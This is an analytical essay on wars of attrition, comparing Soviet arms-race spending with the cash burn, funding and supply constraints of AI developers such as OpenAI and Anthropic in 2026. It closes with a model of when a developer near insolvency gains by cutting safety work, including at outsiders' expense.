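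Soviet leaders publicly contradicted each other about military spending. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, put it at 3 percent of GNP in March 1989, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, put it at 9 percent in May, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*. Harrison also discusses a photocopied Soviet report, dated 1981, with much higher spending figures than any of these. The economist Peter Wiles received it unsolicited in the early 1990s, and nobody has been able to confirm that it is genuine.

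Whatever the exact level, the trend fits the bankruptcy claim poorly. In the arms race model, the military share should rise until the state can't bear it. By the CIA's estimates, the Soviet share fell from 24 percent in 1951 to 14 percent in 1959, then stayed between 14 and 16 percent until 1990. Weapons purchases levelled off between 1975 and 1984. The agency was slow to notice this and kept reporting until 1983 that total military spending was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year.

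Military spending was still a much heavier burden for the Soviet Union than for the United States. A CIA paper with figures for 1983 puts it at about 14 percent of GNP in the Soviet Union and 7 percent in the United States.

### Choosing weapons that cost the rival more

In a 1972 report, Andrew Marshall, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, proposed treating the arms race as a long competition. In the summary, which the German website NachDenkSeiten has translated, he advised the United States to define its goals in the race and find the most effective way to compete. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Competitive Strategies Concept*, he wanted the country to use lasting advantages such as advanced technology and a more productive economy.

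A state can try to exhaust its rival through cost imposition, which means choosing programmes that are more of a burden for the rival to answer than for the state to carry out. Suppose one state has an income of $100 billion and its rival has $50 billion. The richer state spends $1 billion on a new bomber, and the rival's cheapest adequate defence costs $600 million. The richer state has spent 1 percent of its income, while the rival has spent 1.2 percent. If the rival instead finds a defence that costs $100 million, it spends only 0.2 percent of its income, and the programme is a greater burden on the richer state.

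Strategists at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American think tank, argue that the B-1 bomber worked as intended by pushing the Soviet military to spend on air defences at the expense of offensive weapons. Ekman calls the Soviet investment in air defence only a qualified success for the United States, because the Soviet air defence command was powerful and might have got the money anyway. He also complains that histories of cost imposition mostly record successes and leave out some of the costs.

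It isn't clear that the United States followed such a plan consistently. Ekman quotes Frank Carlucci, one of Ronald Reagan's defence secretaries, denying that the aim was to bankrupt the Soviet Union or undermine its economy. The Pentagon set up a council on competitive strategies in the 1980s, but David Andre, who reviewed its work, found that it never led the defence secretary to make a decision directly about the long-term competition with the Soviet Union.

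### Did the Strategic Defense Initiative bankrupt the Soviet Union?

In March 1983 Reagan announced research into defences that could shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles, some of them based in space. Supporters of this programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), argue that it confronted the Soviet Union with a technological race it couldn't afford. Ekman gives this view some support, since SDI seems to have prompted Gorbachev to admit that his country could no longer afford to compete militarily.

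Missile defence is an unpromising way to impose costs on a rival that can answer it cheaply with more missiles. The CIA's history describes earlier Pentagon calculations based on the agency's cost figures. For each dollar the Soviet Union added to its attacking forces, the United States would have had to spend three dollars to protect 70 percent of its industry, or two dollars to protect 60 percent.

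Podvig used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the Soviet defence industry, to find out how the Soviet Union planned to respond to SDI. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large packages of research on missile defence and space weapons, known as D-20 and SK-1000. Together they were nominally about as large as SDI. But most of the projects were years old, and the defence industry had put almost every Soviet satellite and launcher into SK-1000, including the Mir space station, probably to protect their funding. Most of the newer projects never got beyond paper research.

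By 1987 the Soviet Union had turned to cheaper countermeasures. Its engineers planned missiles with a shorter boost phase, the stage when they are easiest to detect, along with better decoys, and weapons to destroy the defending satellites. The Soviets estimated that the package containing several of the anti-satellite weapons would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. The country deployed few of these measures because it would need most of them only if arms control failed.

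Podvig finds no evidence that SDI or the response to it substantially increased the burden on the Soviet economy. He considers Soviet cost figures very unreliable, so he relies mainly on which systems the Soviet Union built and tested. That method could miss some research spending but is unlikely to miss a programme large enough to bankrupt the country.

Soviet military spending accelerated from 1985 to 1987, according to the CIA's history, as purchases of aircraft and missiles jumped. The general American military build-up may have contributed, but the history does not establish whether it did. Weapons purchases then fell sharply. The Kataev papers show that moving resources to civilian uses became a prominent subject only around 1988, after the main decisions about SDI.

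The economic collapse had many other causes. Oil prices fell after 1985, and the Chernobyl nuclear accident and an earthquake in Armenia did great damage. Bad weather between 1984 and 1987 cost farms an estimated 30 billion roubles. Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol reduced tax revenue, and his partial reforms weakened central planning before markets could replace it. Harrison notes that Gorbachev reduced the military's claims on resources in the late 1980s to leave more for investment and consumption. This should have relieved the economy, but it began to collapse in 1990.

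The Soviet Union left the arms race before its money ran out. Gorbachev was changing priorities under economic pressure when he announced a 14.2 percent cut in military spending. The money ran out in 1991, when the republics refused to support the central budget, inflation accelerated and factories turned to barter. Decades of heavy military spending may well have hastened this fiscal collapse, since the resources could have gone to consumers and industry, but nobody has shown by how much.

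### Can either side outspend the other in AI?

American developers depend on capital markets to pay for AI, while China relies on state banks and debt. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay of October 2026, Niall Ferguson, the internet researcher Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, argue that capital and debt will affect how long each country can compete. The Chinese business site Huxiu published a translation, *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文：AI是“帝国技术”，中美将重演帝国兴衰？* (2026).

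State banks can keep lending when private investors would stop. In January 2025, the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, over five years for companies across the AI industry. Such support makes a Chinese developer less likely to run out of money if investors panic. It can also keep weak projects going, as soft budget constraints did in Soviet-style economies, and the losses then add to public debt.

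Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt think a great power can afford two of three things: technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare. They note that the United States spent about $881 billion on interest in 2024, more than the $874 billion it spent on defence. These figures don't show how much the country can afford to spend. It borrows in its own currency and could raise taxes, so its spending limit depends on what voters will accept and what interest rate lenders demand.

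Many American strategists believe that the first country to develop artificial general intelligence will gain a decisive advantage over all others. If they are right, it could make sense to spend far more than China for even a short lead. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, described this argument in *Foreign Policy* in August 2026, in an article that Huxiu published in Chinese as *哈佛大学教授：美国正在豪赌AI，但要是赌输了怎么办？* (2026).

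Allison worries about what happens if the bet fails. He says Chinese AI companies invest about a tenth as much as the largest American technology companies and produce models that perform nearly as well, at about 1 percent of the price. In *The Silicon Valley-Chinese AI Football Game is Tied 28-28*, Baker (2026) reports a smaller price difference, with Chinese developers typically charging less than a fifth of American prices and often less than a tenth.

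At market exchange rates, the American economy is roughly one and a half times the size of China's. If American companies spend ten times as much on AI as Chinese companies, their spending is nearly seven times as large relative to the economy. By the logic of cost imposition, China would be the one imposing costs. But American companies, unlike navies, expect to earn most of this money back, so the comparison will look very different if AI is as profitable as they hope.

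A crash could also spread a shortage of money from the private sector to the government. Allison warns that it might cause a recession worse than the one after 2008 and disrupt plans for military investment. He also reports that President Donald Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, are all trying to make the US government a major shareholder in leading AI companies. If they succeed, a developer that runs short of money will have a stronger claim to taxpayers' money, and its rivals will have to estimate how much Congress is willing to spend.

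The Soviet precedent is a poor guide to whether China would give up. The Soviet economy had slowed badly by the 1980s, while China's has grown faster than America's for decades. In the arms race model, faster growth makes it easier each year to match a rival. Ekman, writing about military competition in 2014, also noted that the Soviet Union had spent 50 percent more than the United States on its armed forces in the decade before the Pentagon adopted competitive strategies, whereas China accounted for 10.8 percent of world military spending and the United States for 38.9 percent.

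Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, question how real the AI race is. They compare the alarm over a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with the American reaction to Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, in 1957. Brookings' June 2026 discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* examined why the two countries had chosen different AI strategies. If China mainly wants cheap AI in wide use and the United States mainly wants the most capable system, each could get much of what it wants even if the other succeeds. Outspending a rival would then be a weak way to make it quit. Their companies would still compete for customers, and both governments would still worry about military uses.

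A state can also try to restrict its rival's resources directly. The United States, for example, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps how a country might expand its own supply of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers while trying to reduce an adversary's. The map contains no numbers, so it can't predict who would win, but it includes the delays in adding each resource, which can hold back even a rich country.

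## Which limits AI developers face in late 2026

A frontier AI developer needs money, electricity, chips and memory. In December 2026, a lack of money threatens some developers much more than others, most clearly OpenAI. Shortages of electricity and memory slow almost everyone building data centres in the United States, while export controls on chips mainly hold back developers in China.

### OpenAI's losses and its burn rate

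The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion. Both figures are correct, because the adjusted loss leaves out the shares that OpenAI gives its staff as part of their pay, which the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) puts at $2.6 billion. The second quarter also has two figures, an adjusted loss of $10.1 billion and the $12.3 billion in Outlook Business' *OpenAI's Q2 revenue rose 18% sequentially to $6.7 billion*, and stock pay probably explains most of that gap too.

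A developer's runway depends only on cash. Paying staff in shares adds to a quarter's loss but uses no cash, while paying for computing in advance uses cash before the cost appears in the accounts. A quarter's loss can therefore be well above or below the cash burned.

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It burned $8 billion in 2025 and in February forecast $25 billion for 2026, according to 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives an earlier forecast of $25 billion for 2026 and $57 billion for 2027, a total of $82 billion, compared with $85 billion now. If the new 2027 forecast holds, most of the increase for 2026 is spending moved forward from 2027.

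OpenAI's forecast may well not hold. Dina reports that the company expects its revenue to triple, from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027. If revenue is treated as cash, total spending would rise from $80 billion to $145 billion. The cash burn, which is spending minus revenue, is a fairly small difference between two large sums, so a 10 percent shortfall in 2027 revenue would add more than $10 billion to it if spending stayed the same. Some costs would fall, though, because serving fewer customers takes fewer chips.

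OpenAI's latest results are encouraging. Revenue rose almost 50 percent in the third quarter, to $10 billion, and the adjusted loss for each dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. But revenue is still far below the forecast of $105 billion, which would require an average of more than $26 billion a quarter. The company's forecasts have also lost some credibility. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says that in October the company reported annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

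### How long OpenAI's money could last

OpenAI's last reported cash balance was more than $73 billion at the end of March, up from $40 billion three months earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports*. At the first quarter's burn rate of $3.7 billion, that money would last nearly five years. But if OpenAI burns $45 billion over the whole year, it will burn about $41 billion in the last nine months, or almost $14 billion a quarter. At that rate, the March balance would last only 16 months.

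On these figures, OpenAI would end 2026 with about $32 billion plus whatever it has raised since March. It has secured about $11 billion of its unfinished $20 billion round, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. The table below illustrates when the money would run out. The first column assumes that OpenAI cuts its planned burn by a quarter, and the last assumes that it repeats 2026's overrun of 80 percent.

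| New money by the end of 2026 | Burn of $30 billion a year | Burn of $40 billion a year | Burn of $72 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | January 2028 | October 2027 | June 2027 |
| $11 billion | June 2028 | January 2028 | August 2027 |
| $20 billion | September 2028 | April 2028 | September 2027 |

The money still to be raised in the funding round would cover less than three months of spending at the forecast burn rate, while another overrun like this year's would use up more than five months of funding.

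The dates in the table are probably too early, because they leave out money that investors have promised but may not have paid yet. OpenAI announced $110 billion in February, but its cash balance and burn suggest that no more than about $37 billion had arrived by the end of March. If the other $70 billion or so has arrived since or still will, OpenAI could last until about early 2029. That estimate uses a July presentation, also reported by Dina, in which OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Even with the full $110 billion, it would need roughly another $120 billion before the end of the decade.

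OpenAI can also make its cash last longer by spending less, but only where it hasn't signed contracts. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts its computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030. Suppliers may agree to delay some of this spending, since a bankrupt customer would pay them much less.

So far, investors have mostly objected to the price of OpenAI's shares. According to Faisal, the company first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, and later settled for $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, the new shares would make up 1.6 percent of the company. If investors valued it at only a quarter as much, shares sold to cover a year's burn of $40 billion would still make up only about 13 percent. As long as OpenAI could make such a sale, it would not be close to exhaustion, even if the sale were painful for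 its present owners.

A lower price may frighten buyers instead of attracting them, because investors who can't see a company's accounts clearly may take a price cut as bad news and offer even less. Landymore reports that one adviser to wealthy investors couldn't find a single client who wanted to take part. OpenAI also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes loans expensive. If it had to pay four percentage points more than a rated company on a $40 billion loan, the extra interest would be $1.6 billion a year, which is small compared with the cash it burns. It would be in much more trouble if lenders refused to lend that much at any interest rate.

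### The forecast that OpenAI would run out by mid-2027

In January 2026, Sebastian Mallaby, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, predicted in The New York Times that OpenAI would run out of money within 18 months. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI could reportedly run out of cash by mid-2027* summarises his argument. Mallaby accepted that investors should in theory support a great technology until it makes a profit, but thought AI companies were spending money too fast for investors to do so. He argued that most people used free services and would switch to another if theirs added advertising or usage limits. Microsoft and Meta could wait for profits because they already had other businesses. Mallaby expected switching to get harder once AI agents had detailed information about their users, but OpenAI might run out of money before then.

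Mallaby was right about the spending. Tom's Hardware cites a projection from the time that OpenAI would burn $40 billion in cash in 2028, and the company now expects to burn more than that in 2026. Without new investment after December 2025, the $40 billion it then held would have run out before the end of 2026. The money lasted because investors added almost as much again within three months.

The evidence on switching is mixed. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, which angered many users, but its revenue kept growing. By August it was earning about $1 billion a year from advertising, which is very little compared with the cash it burns. More than half of its revenue now comes from businesses, so Mallaby's point about people who use free services matters less than it did.

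Mallaby's forecast that OpenAI will run out of money by June 2027 has half a year left, and its date is probably too early. In the table above, OpenAI runs out by then only if it gets none of the new money and its costs overrun by another 80 percent. But OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in the first half of 2027, and if that sale failed, the forecast might be off by only a few months. Until one of the large developers drops out, nobody can test the claim that companies with profits from other businesses will outlast those without them.

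### Anthropic's cash and its bills

Anthropic replenished its funds within a few days in November. It received $91.6 billion from its public sale of shares, and it reports that seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion worth privately. Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The company sold more shares than it had planned, at $83 each.

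AI shares were falling at the time, as investors worried about the industry's spending and about tighter regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to ABC News, and about $1.4 trillion by early December. A company keeps the money it has already raised when its share price falls, so the fall mainly hurts competitors that still have to sell shares. It has therefore harmed OpenAI more than Anthropic.

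Anthropic expected to have roughly $200 billion in cash and short-term investments after its listing, according to *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* (Phillips, 2026). It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Adding the proceeds of the share sales would bring that to about $264 billion, but the September figure includes a credit line, so $200 billion is the more cautious estimate.

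Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million in the third quarter, compared with OpenAI's $13.5 billion, with stock pay included in both figures. Anthropic's net loss was $23.3 billion, but almost all of that was an accounting charge on its convertible notes, loans that lenders can exchange for shares. The notes become more valuable as the company does, and Anthropic records the increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company.

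Its revenue was also higher, at $17 billion. The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts all the sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This shouldn't change the comparison of losses much, since a company that counts the partner's share as revenue also has to count it as a cost.

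The danger for Anthropic is its long-term contracts. It has committed about $895 billion, mostly to computing, and roughly half falls due before the end of 2030. That averages about $105 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing and its other costs were $30 billion a year, it would burn $67 billion a year and use up $200 billion in three years.

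Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, down from 144 percent in the second. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, writes that the company can easily pay for its computing if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but may struggle to meet its commitments if demand for its products is nearly saturated. Williams also notes that, among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash than Anthropic in June. Anthropic is therefore safe for longer than OpenAI, though a long slump in demand would threaten both.

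### Competitors that have other businesses

Google's parent, Alphabet, and Facebook's parent, Meta, can pay for AI out of advertising. In 2024 they earned profits of about $100 billion and $62 billion respectively. They started 2026 planning capital spending of $175–185 billion and $115–135 billion, mostly on data centres and their equipment. This spending has pushed both companies into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and construction than their businesses bring in.

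Negative free cash flow is less dangerous for companies like Alphabet and Meta, whose operations earn cash, than for a developer whose operations lose money. Suppose a company earns $150 billion in cash from its operations and spends $180 billion on construction, burning $30 billion. If it halves its construction, it has $60 billion to spare. A developer that loses $30 billion on its operations would still lose that money if it stopped building. Alphabet and Meta couldn't halve their spending overnight, because they have signed leases and purchase contracts that last many years, but they would run out of money only if advertising collapsed as well as AI. A more realistic danger is that they give up because their shareholders decide AI isn't profitable.

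SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's xAI in February, falls somewhere in between. The Information reports that SpaceX burned $16 billion in the second quarter, on revenue of $7.8 billion. That burn was higher than OpenAI's quarterly average for the rest of the year, and equal to about a fifth of what SpaceX had raised on the stock market in June. Without its $18.4 billion of capital spending, mainly on AI data centres, SpaceX would have had a small surplus. It can also rent out the data centres, and Anthropic is one of its customers.

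Several of these companies have reason to keep a competitor in business. Google competes with Anthropic, but it also owns part of Anthropic and expects about $121 billion from it for cloud services. Sky had no such reason to keep British Satellite Broadcasting in business. If Anthropic ran short of money, Google would have to weigh the gain from losing a competitor against the loss of one of its largest customers.

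### Electricity, chips and memory

AI developers can't get an immediate grid connection by paying more. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. In northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, the utility Dominion Energy warned in 2024 that the largest new data centres might wait up to seven years for power.

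Such a delay slows every developer that is still building, but it harms some more than others. If a developer has bought $30 billion worth of chips that will be useful for five years, each year they sit idle wastes $6 billion. A company like Alphabet could easily absorb that loss, but a developer with little cash might not survive it. A developer can generate its own power, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, Tennessee, though this usually costs more than grid power.

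Local opposition has a similar effect. The research group Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American data centre projects that residents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Opposition tends to protect companies whose data centres are already running, because closing an existing data centre is much harder than blocking a new one.

Chinese developers are limited more by chips than by electricity. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but American export controls limit which chips its companies can buy. The United States has sometimes relaxed the controls, as in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful chip but no longer its best.

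Plentiful power partly makes up for worse chips. In 2025, the consultancy SemiAnalysis compared a Huawei system of 384 Chinese chips with Nvidia's leading system. Huawei's had about 1.7 times the computing power but used almost four times as much electricity. A country with power to spare can accept the extra consumption, provided it can make enough chips. Export controls therefore slow Chinese developers and raise their costs without forcing them to stop.

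Chips have also been scarce for American developers. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations and on $5 billion of computing rented on short contracts. According to its filing, this computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If the short contracts cost 13 percent more, the extra cost would equal the company's whole operating loss.

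This shortage may be easing. In early December, The Information also reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Anthropic's commitments to pay today's prices for years protect it in a shortage, but if chips get cheaper, they could leave it paying more than developers that rent at short notice.

Memory is harder to replace. AI chips need large amounts of very fast memory, and only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. AI data centres now use so much memory that phone and computer makers are short of it too. SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion on the stock market in July 2026, but a new memory factory takes years to build. Until new factories open, the shortage slows everyone, especially companies that didn't sign supply contracts early.

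### How one buyer can raise its rivals' costs

A company that buys up a scarce input can hurt its rivals without cutting its own prices. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). They pointed out that a company that makes its rivals' inputs more expensive can profit at once, unlike an attacker in a price war. Rivals with higher costs produce less or charge more, so the market price rises. The company gains if that price rises by more than its own average cost does.

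Suppose each unit of an AI service sells for $30 and needs $10 worth of memory. A large developer signs contracts for most of the available supply, and the price of the rest doubles to $20. The contracts cover 80 percent of the developer's needs at the old price, so its average memory cost rises by only $2, to $12. Its rivals pay $20. If they pass on $6 of the increase, the service sells for $36, and the large developer makes $4 more on each unit while its rivals make $4 less.

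A rival that sells 500 million units a month then burns an extra $2 billion a month. If it has $24 billion and was already burning $2 billion a month, its runway shrinks from 12 months to six. The large developer makes money while it waits, so unlike in a price war, it doesn't need more cash than its rival.

OpenAI's purchases of memory could have raised prices for other developers. In October 2025 it signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix, which planned to supply up to 900,000 wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) a month. Press estimates put this at about 40 percent of world output. OpenAI planned data centres that would need enormous amounts of memory, so the agreements don't prove that it meant to hurt anyone, but a large buyer pushes up the price for others whether it intends to or not. The buyer also has to be able to use what it orders to gain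 an advantage, and a developer that runs short of money may end up with expensive contracts it can't use.

Suppliers have reasons to resist such a strategy, because a single surviving developer could bargain down their prices. Micron, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC were among the companies that bought Anthropic's shares privately in November, so they now have a financial interest in keeping it supplied.

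Developers are also competing on price. OpenAI cut prices aggressively, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. OpenAI more likely wanted to win back customers than to make Anthropic run out of money, since OpenAI has less money than Anthropic, and its revenue did grow.

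### Where the war of attrition fits badly

In the simple war of attrition, staying in costs the same amount every year and earns nothing until the rival leaves. But AI developers earn money while they compete, and they earn more as their models improve. In the earlier $100 billion race, if growing revenue cut each competitor's net cost from $10 billion to $2 billion a year, the contest would last 25 years on average instead of five. If revenue covers the whole cost, nobody has a reason to quit. Anthropic is close to that point, at least until its largest bills arrive.

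The market may also have room for several survivors. If three developers would each lose $10 billion a year but two would each earn $15 billion, one of the three has to leave, and each would prefer that another did. If all three can make a profit, there is no war of attrition. *The Generalized War of Attrition* (1999), by Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer, studies a contest with room for a fixed number of firms. It finds that when firms can stop paying as soon as they quit, the weakest leave immediately until there is only one firm too many, and the remaining firms then wait a long time for one more to leave. By that reasoning, the departure of smaller AI laboratories would be little help in predicting how soon a large one will leave.

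The third difference is that AI developers' budgets can refill, so even a small chance of rescue can justify staying in. OpenAI plans to burn about $3.3 billion a month in 2027. If its $1.25 trillion valuation roughly measures the prize, a 0.3 percent chance of a decisive rescue each month (3.3 ÷ 1,250) is about enough to justify continuing. OpenAI would therefore have reason to continue until it couldn't pay, which makes a visible collapse more likely than in a contest where budgets are fixed and known.

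Raising more money also depends on technical success. OpenAI regained momentum in the autumn partly by releasing better models, and Anthropic could raise so much because businesses wanted its coding tools. In Klumpp's model of many battles, winning a battle brings a competitor closer to victory but doesn't add to its budget. In AI, winning also attracts customers and investors who pay for the next battle, so a technical lead and a financial lead tend to grow together.

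### Will exhaustion decide the contest?

The best argument that running out of money will decide the AI race is that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on growth that hasn't happened yet. They have signed contracts that make sense only if their revenue multiplies, and they can't easily slow down if it doesn't. Their customers can switch, their competitors are cutting prices, and the investors who might rescue one of them are also losing money on AI shares. OpenAI missed its forecast of this year's cash burn by 80 percent, and with another miss it could use up most of its known cash before the end of 2027. Alphabet and Meta could wait out such a slump because they have other sources of income, and they would then lead the field even if their researchers were no better.

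The best argument against this view is that developers whose products sell can still raise money. Investors have just given Anthropic more than $117 billion in a falling market, and they value OpenAI at over a trillion dollars even as they argue about the price. OpenAI loses less on each dollar of revenue than it did six months ago. A developer in financial trouble could also stop training new models for a while and rely on revenue from its existing ones, though it would soon fall behind. If a developer did fail, another company would probably take over its staff and chips, as happened with Inflection and Adept, so the remaining developers would still face competition.

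At the forecast burn rate, OpenAI's known cash, including the $11 billion from its latest round, lasts until January 2028. A decisive breakthrough by any competitor could settle the race before then, but the combined hazard rate would have to be about 60 percent a year for that to be more likely than not. At 20 percent a year, OpenAI would need more money first in about four cases out of five.

Running out of money is less likely to decide the race as a whole, because it would have to eliminate all but one of several well-funded companies, and Chinese developers can also draw on state banks. The danger is real for OpenAI, which needs investors to keep agreeing to large new sums for years. A single refusal at the wrong time could end its independence, even if its models were the best in the world.

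## Why a competitor close to running out may cut safety, and why it may not

A developer that depends on new investment has to reach its next goal, such as a better model or a sales target, before its money runs out. It can sometimes get there sooner by cutting safety, for example by testing a system less, employing fewer people to look for dangers, releasing the system earlier, or setting weaker limits on what customers may do with it. Developers are mostly free to do this. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management is still voluntary (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*).

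Some of these cuts save money directly, but the larger saving usually comes from releasing sooner. The hypothetical laboratory has $6 billion and spends $500 million a month. If $20 million of that monthly spending goes to safety staff and tests, cutting all of it would extend the runway only from 12 months to 12.5. Releasing a model two months early would reduce spending before the release by $1 billion.

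### When cutting safety pays

The argument that a firm close to running out of resources will cut safety has three premises. First, missing the next goal would end the firm or leave its owners with little. Second, cutting safety makes the firm more likely to reach that goal. Third, much of the harm from an accident falls on people outside the firm.

Suppose success is worth 100 units of money to the firm's owners. With full safety, the firm succeeds with probability 0.4. With less safety, it reaches its goal with probability 0.6 but also has a 0.2 chance of an accident, which ends the firm even if it has reached the goal. If the firm misses the goal and has no accident, it still has a continuation value W, which is what a buyer would pay for it or what it could earn from its existing products.

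With full safety, the owners expect 0.4 × 100 + 0.6W, or 40 + 0.6W. With less safety, they expect 0.8 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4W), or 48 + 0.32W. The two are equal when W is about 29, so the firm gains by cutting safety if W is lower than that.

| Continuation value W | Full safety | Less safety | Better for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 48 | Less safety |
| 20 | 52 | 54.4 | Less safety |
| 40 | 64 | 60.8 | Full safety |
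| 60 | 76 | 67.2 | Full safety |

An accident destroys W, so a firm that will be worthless anyway if it misses its goal has much less to lose by being careless.

These figures count only the firm's own gains and losses. A firm can gain from cutting safety, but the harm to outsiders is a reason to stop it. If W is zero and an accident does 300 worth of damage to other people, cutting safety gains the owners 8 and costs everyone else 60 on average.

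The threshold is about 29 percent of what success is worth, so even a very large company can fall below it. If its owners think success is worth $3 trillion and a miss would leave them with $500 billion, W is only 17 percent of the value of success. A laboratory can run out of cash and still have a high W if a buyer wants its researchers, as Microsoft wanted Inflection's.

The result also depends on how dangerous the cuts are. If the chance of an accident were 10 percent instead of 20, the threshold would rise to 58. If the chance of an accident were above one-third, cutting safety would never help, even for a firm with nothing to lose, because the accident risk would outweigh the better chance of success. Cutting safety also wouldn't help if the accident risk stayed at 20 percent but the cuts raised the chance of success only to 50 percent.

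A firm may cross the threshold well before it runs out of money. Suppose W starts at 60 and falls by 5 a month as the firm spends its cash. After seven months W is 25, so the owners gain by cutting safety even though the firm has enough money for another five months.

### Accidents that come after the money is gone

So far, the example has assumed that the accident happens early enough to hurt the owners. Suppose instead that it happens only after two years, perhaps because criminals need that long to learn how to misuse a model, and that the firm's money runs out after one. If the firm misses its goal, the owners will have sold what was left before the accident, so they keep all of W. Cutting safety is then worth 48 + 0.4W, and the threshold rises from 29 to 40.

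If the firm succeeds, its owners may also be able to sell their shares before the accident. In that case the accident doesn't affect their payoff, and cutting safety is worth 60 + 0.4W to them. They gain by it whenever W is below 100, that is, whenever success is worth more than a miss.

This assumes that buyers don't suspect anything. A suspicious buyer will pay less, especially if it takes on legal responsibility for the firm's products. A buyer that only hires the staff and licenses the technology can generally avoid that responsibility.

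An expected rescue can make a firm more careful or less careful, depending on what triggers it. If the owners expect a rescuer to leave them with 40 after a missed goal, they have something to lose, so they will keep full safety. If they expect to keep W even after an accident, cutting safety is worth 48 + 0.52W, and the threshold again rises to 100.

### Owners with little left to lose

Limited liability means that a firm's owners can lose no more than they put in. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) explained why this gives the owners of an indebted firm a reason to switch to riskier projects once they have the lenders' money. If a risky project succeeds, the owners keep most of the gain, and if it fails, the lenders bear much of the loss. Economists call this risk-shifting.

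Debt can push a firm below the safety threshold. Suppose the firm in the example would be worth 35 after a miss. Without debt, its owners do better with full safety. If the firm owes lenders 20, success is worth 80 to the owners and a miss 15, so they expect 41 with full safety and 43.2 with less. Cutting safety gains the owners 2.2 but loses the lenders 4 on average, because it creates a one-in-five chance of an accident that wipes out their loan.

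Banks provide the extreme case, which economists call gambling for resurrection. If a bank owes depositors 100 but has only 95, closing now leaves its owners with nothing, and the government's deposit insurer pays the missing 5. If the bank instead makes risky loans that are equally likely to leave it with 110 or 70, the owners expect to gain 5, while the insurer's expected loss triples to 15.

American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mainly for housing, were in this position in the 1980s. According to the FDIC's *An Examination of the Banking Crises of the 1980s and Early 1990s*, the federal insurer covered about 4,000 of them in 1980, with combined assets of $604 billion. They were losing money because a sharp rise in interest rates forced them to pay depositors more while their old mortgages still earned low rates. The economist Rebel Cole found that the associations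 that regulators dealt with between 1980 and 1988 had been insolvent for about 18 months on average.

*The Failure and Survival of Thrifts* (Benston, Carhill and Olasov, 1991) gives estimates of $150 billion to $300 billion for the cost of the thrift failures. Gambling can explain only part of that, because interest rates had caused heavy losses before it began. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Insured depositors had no reason to withdraw their money from an insolvent thrift, but nobody insures an AI developer's investors. A developer can gamble only until its cash runs out or new investors stop believing in it.

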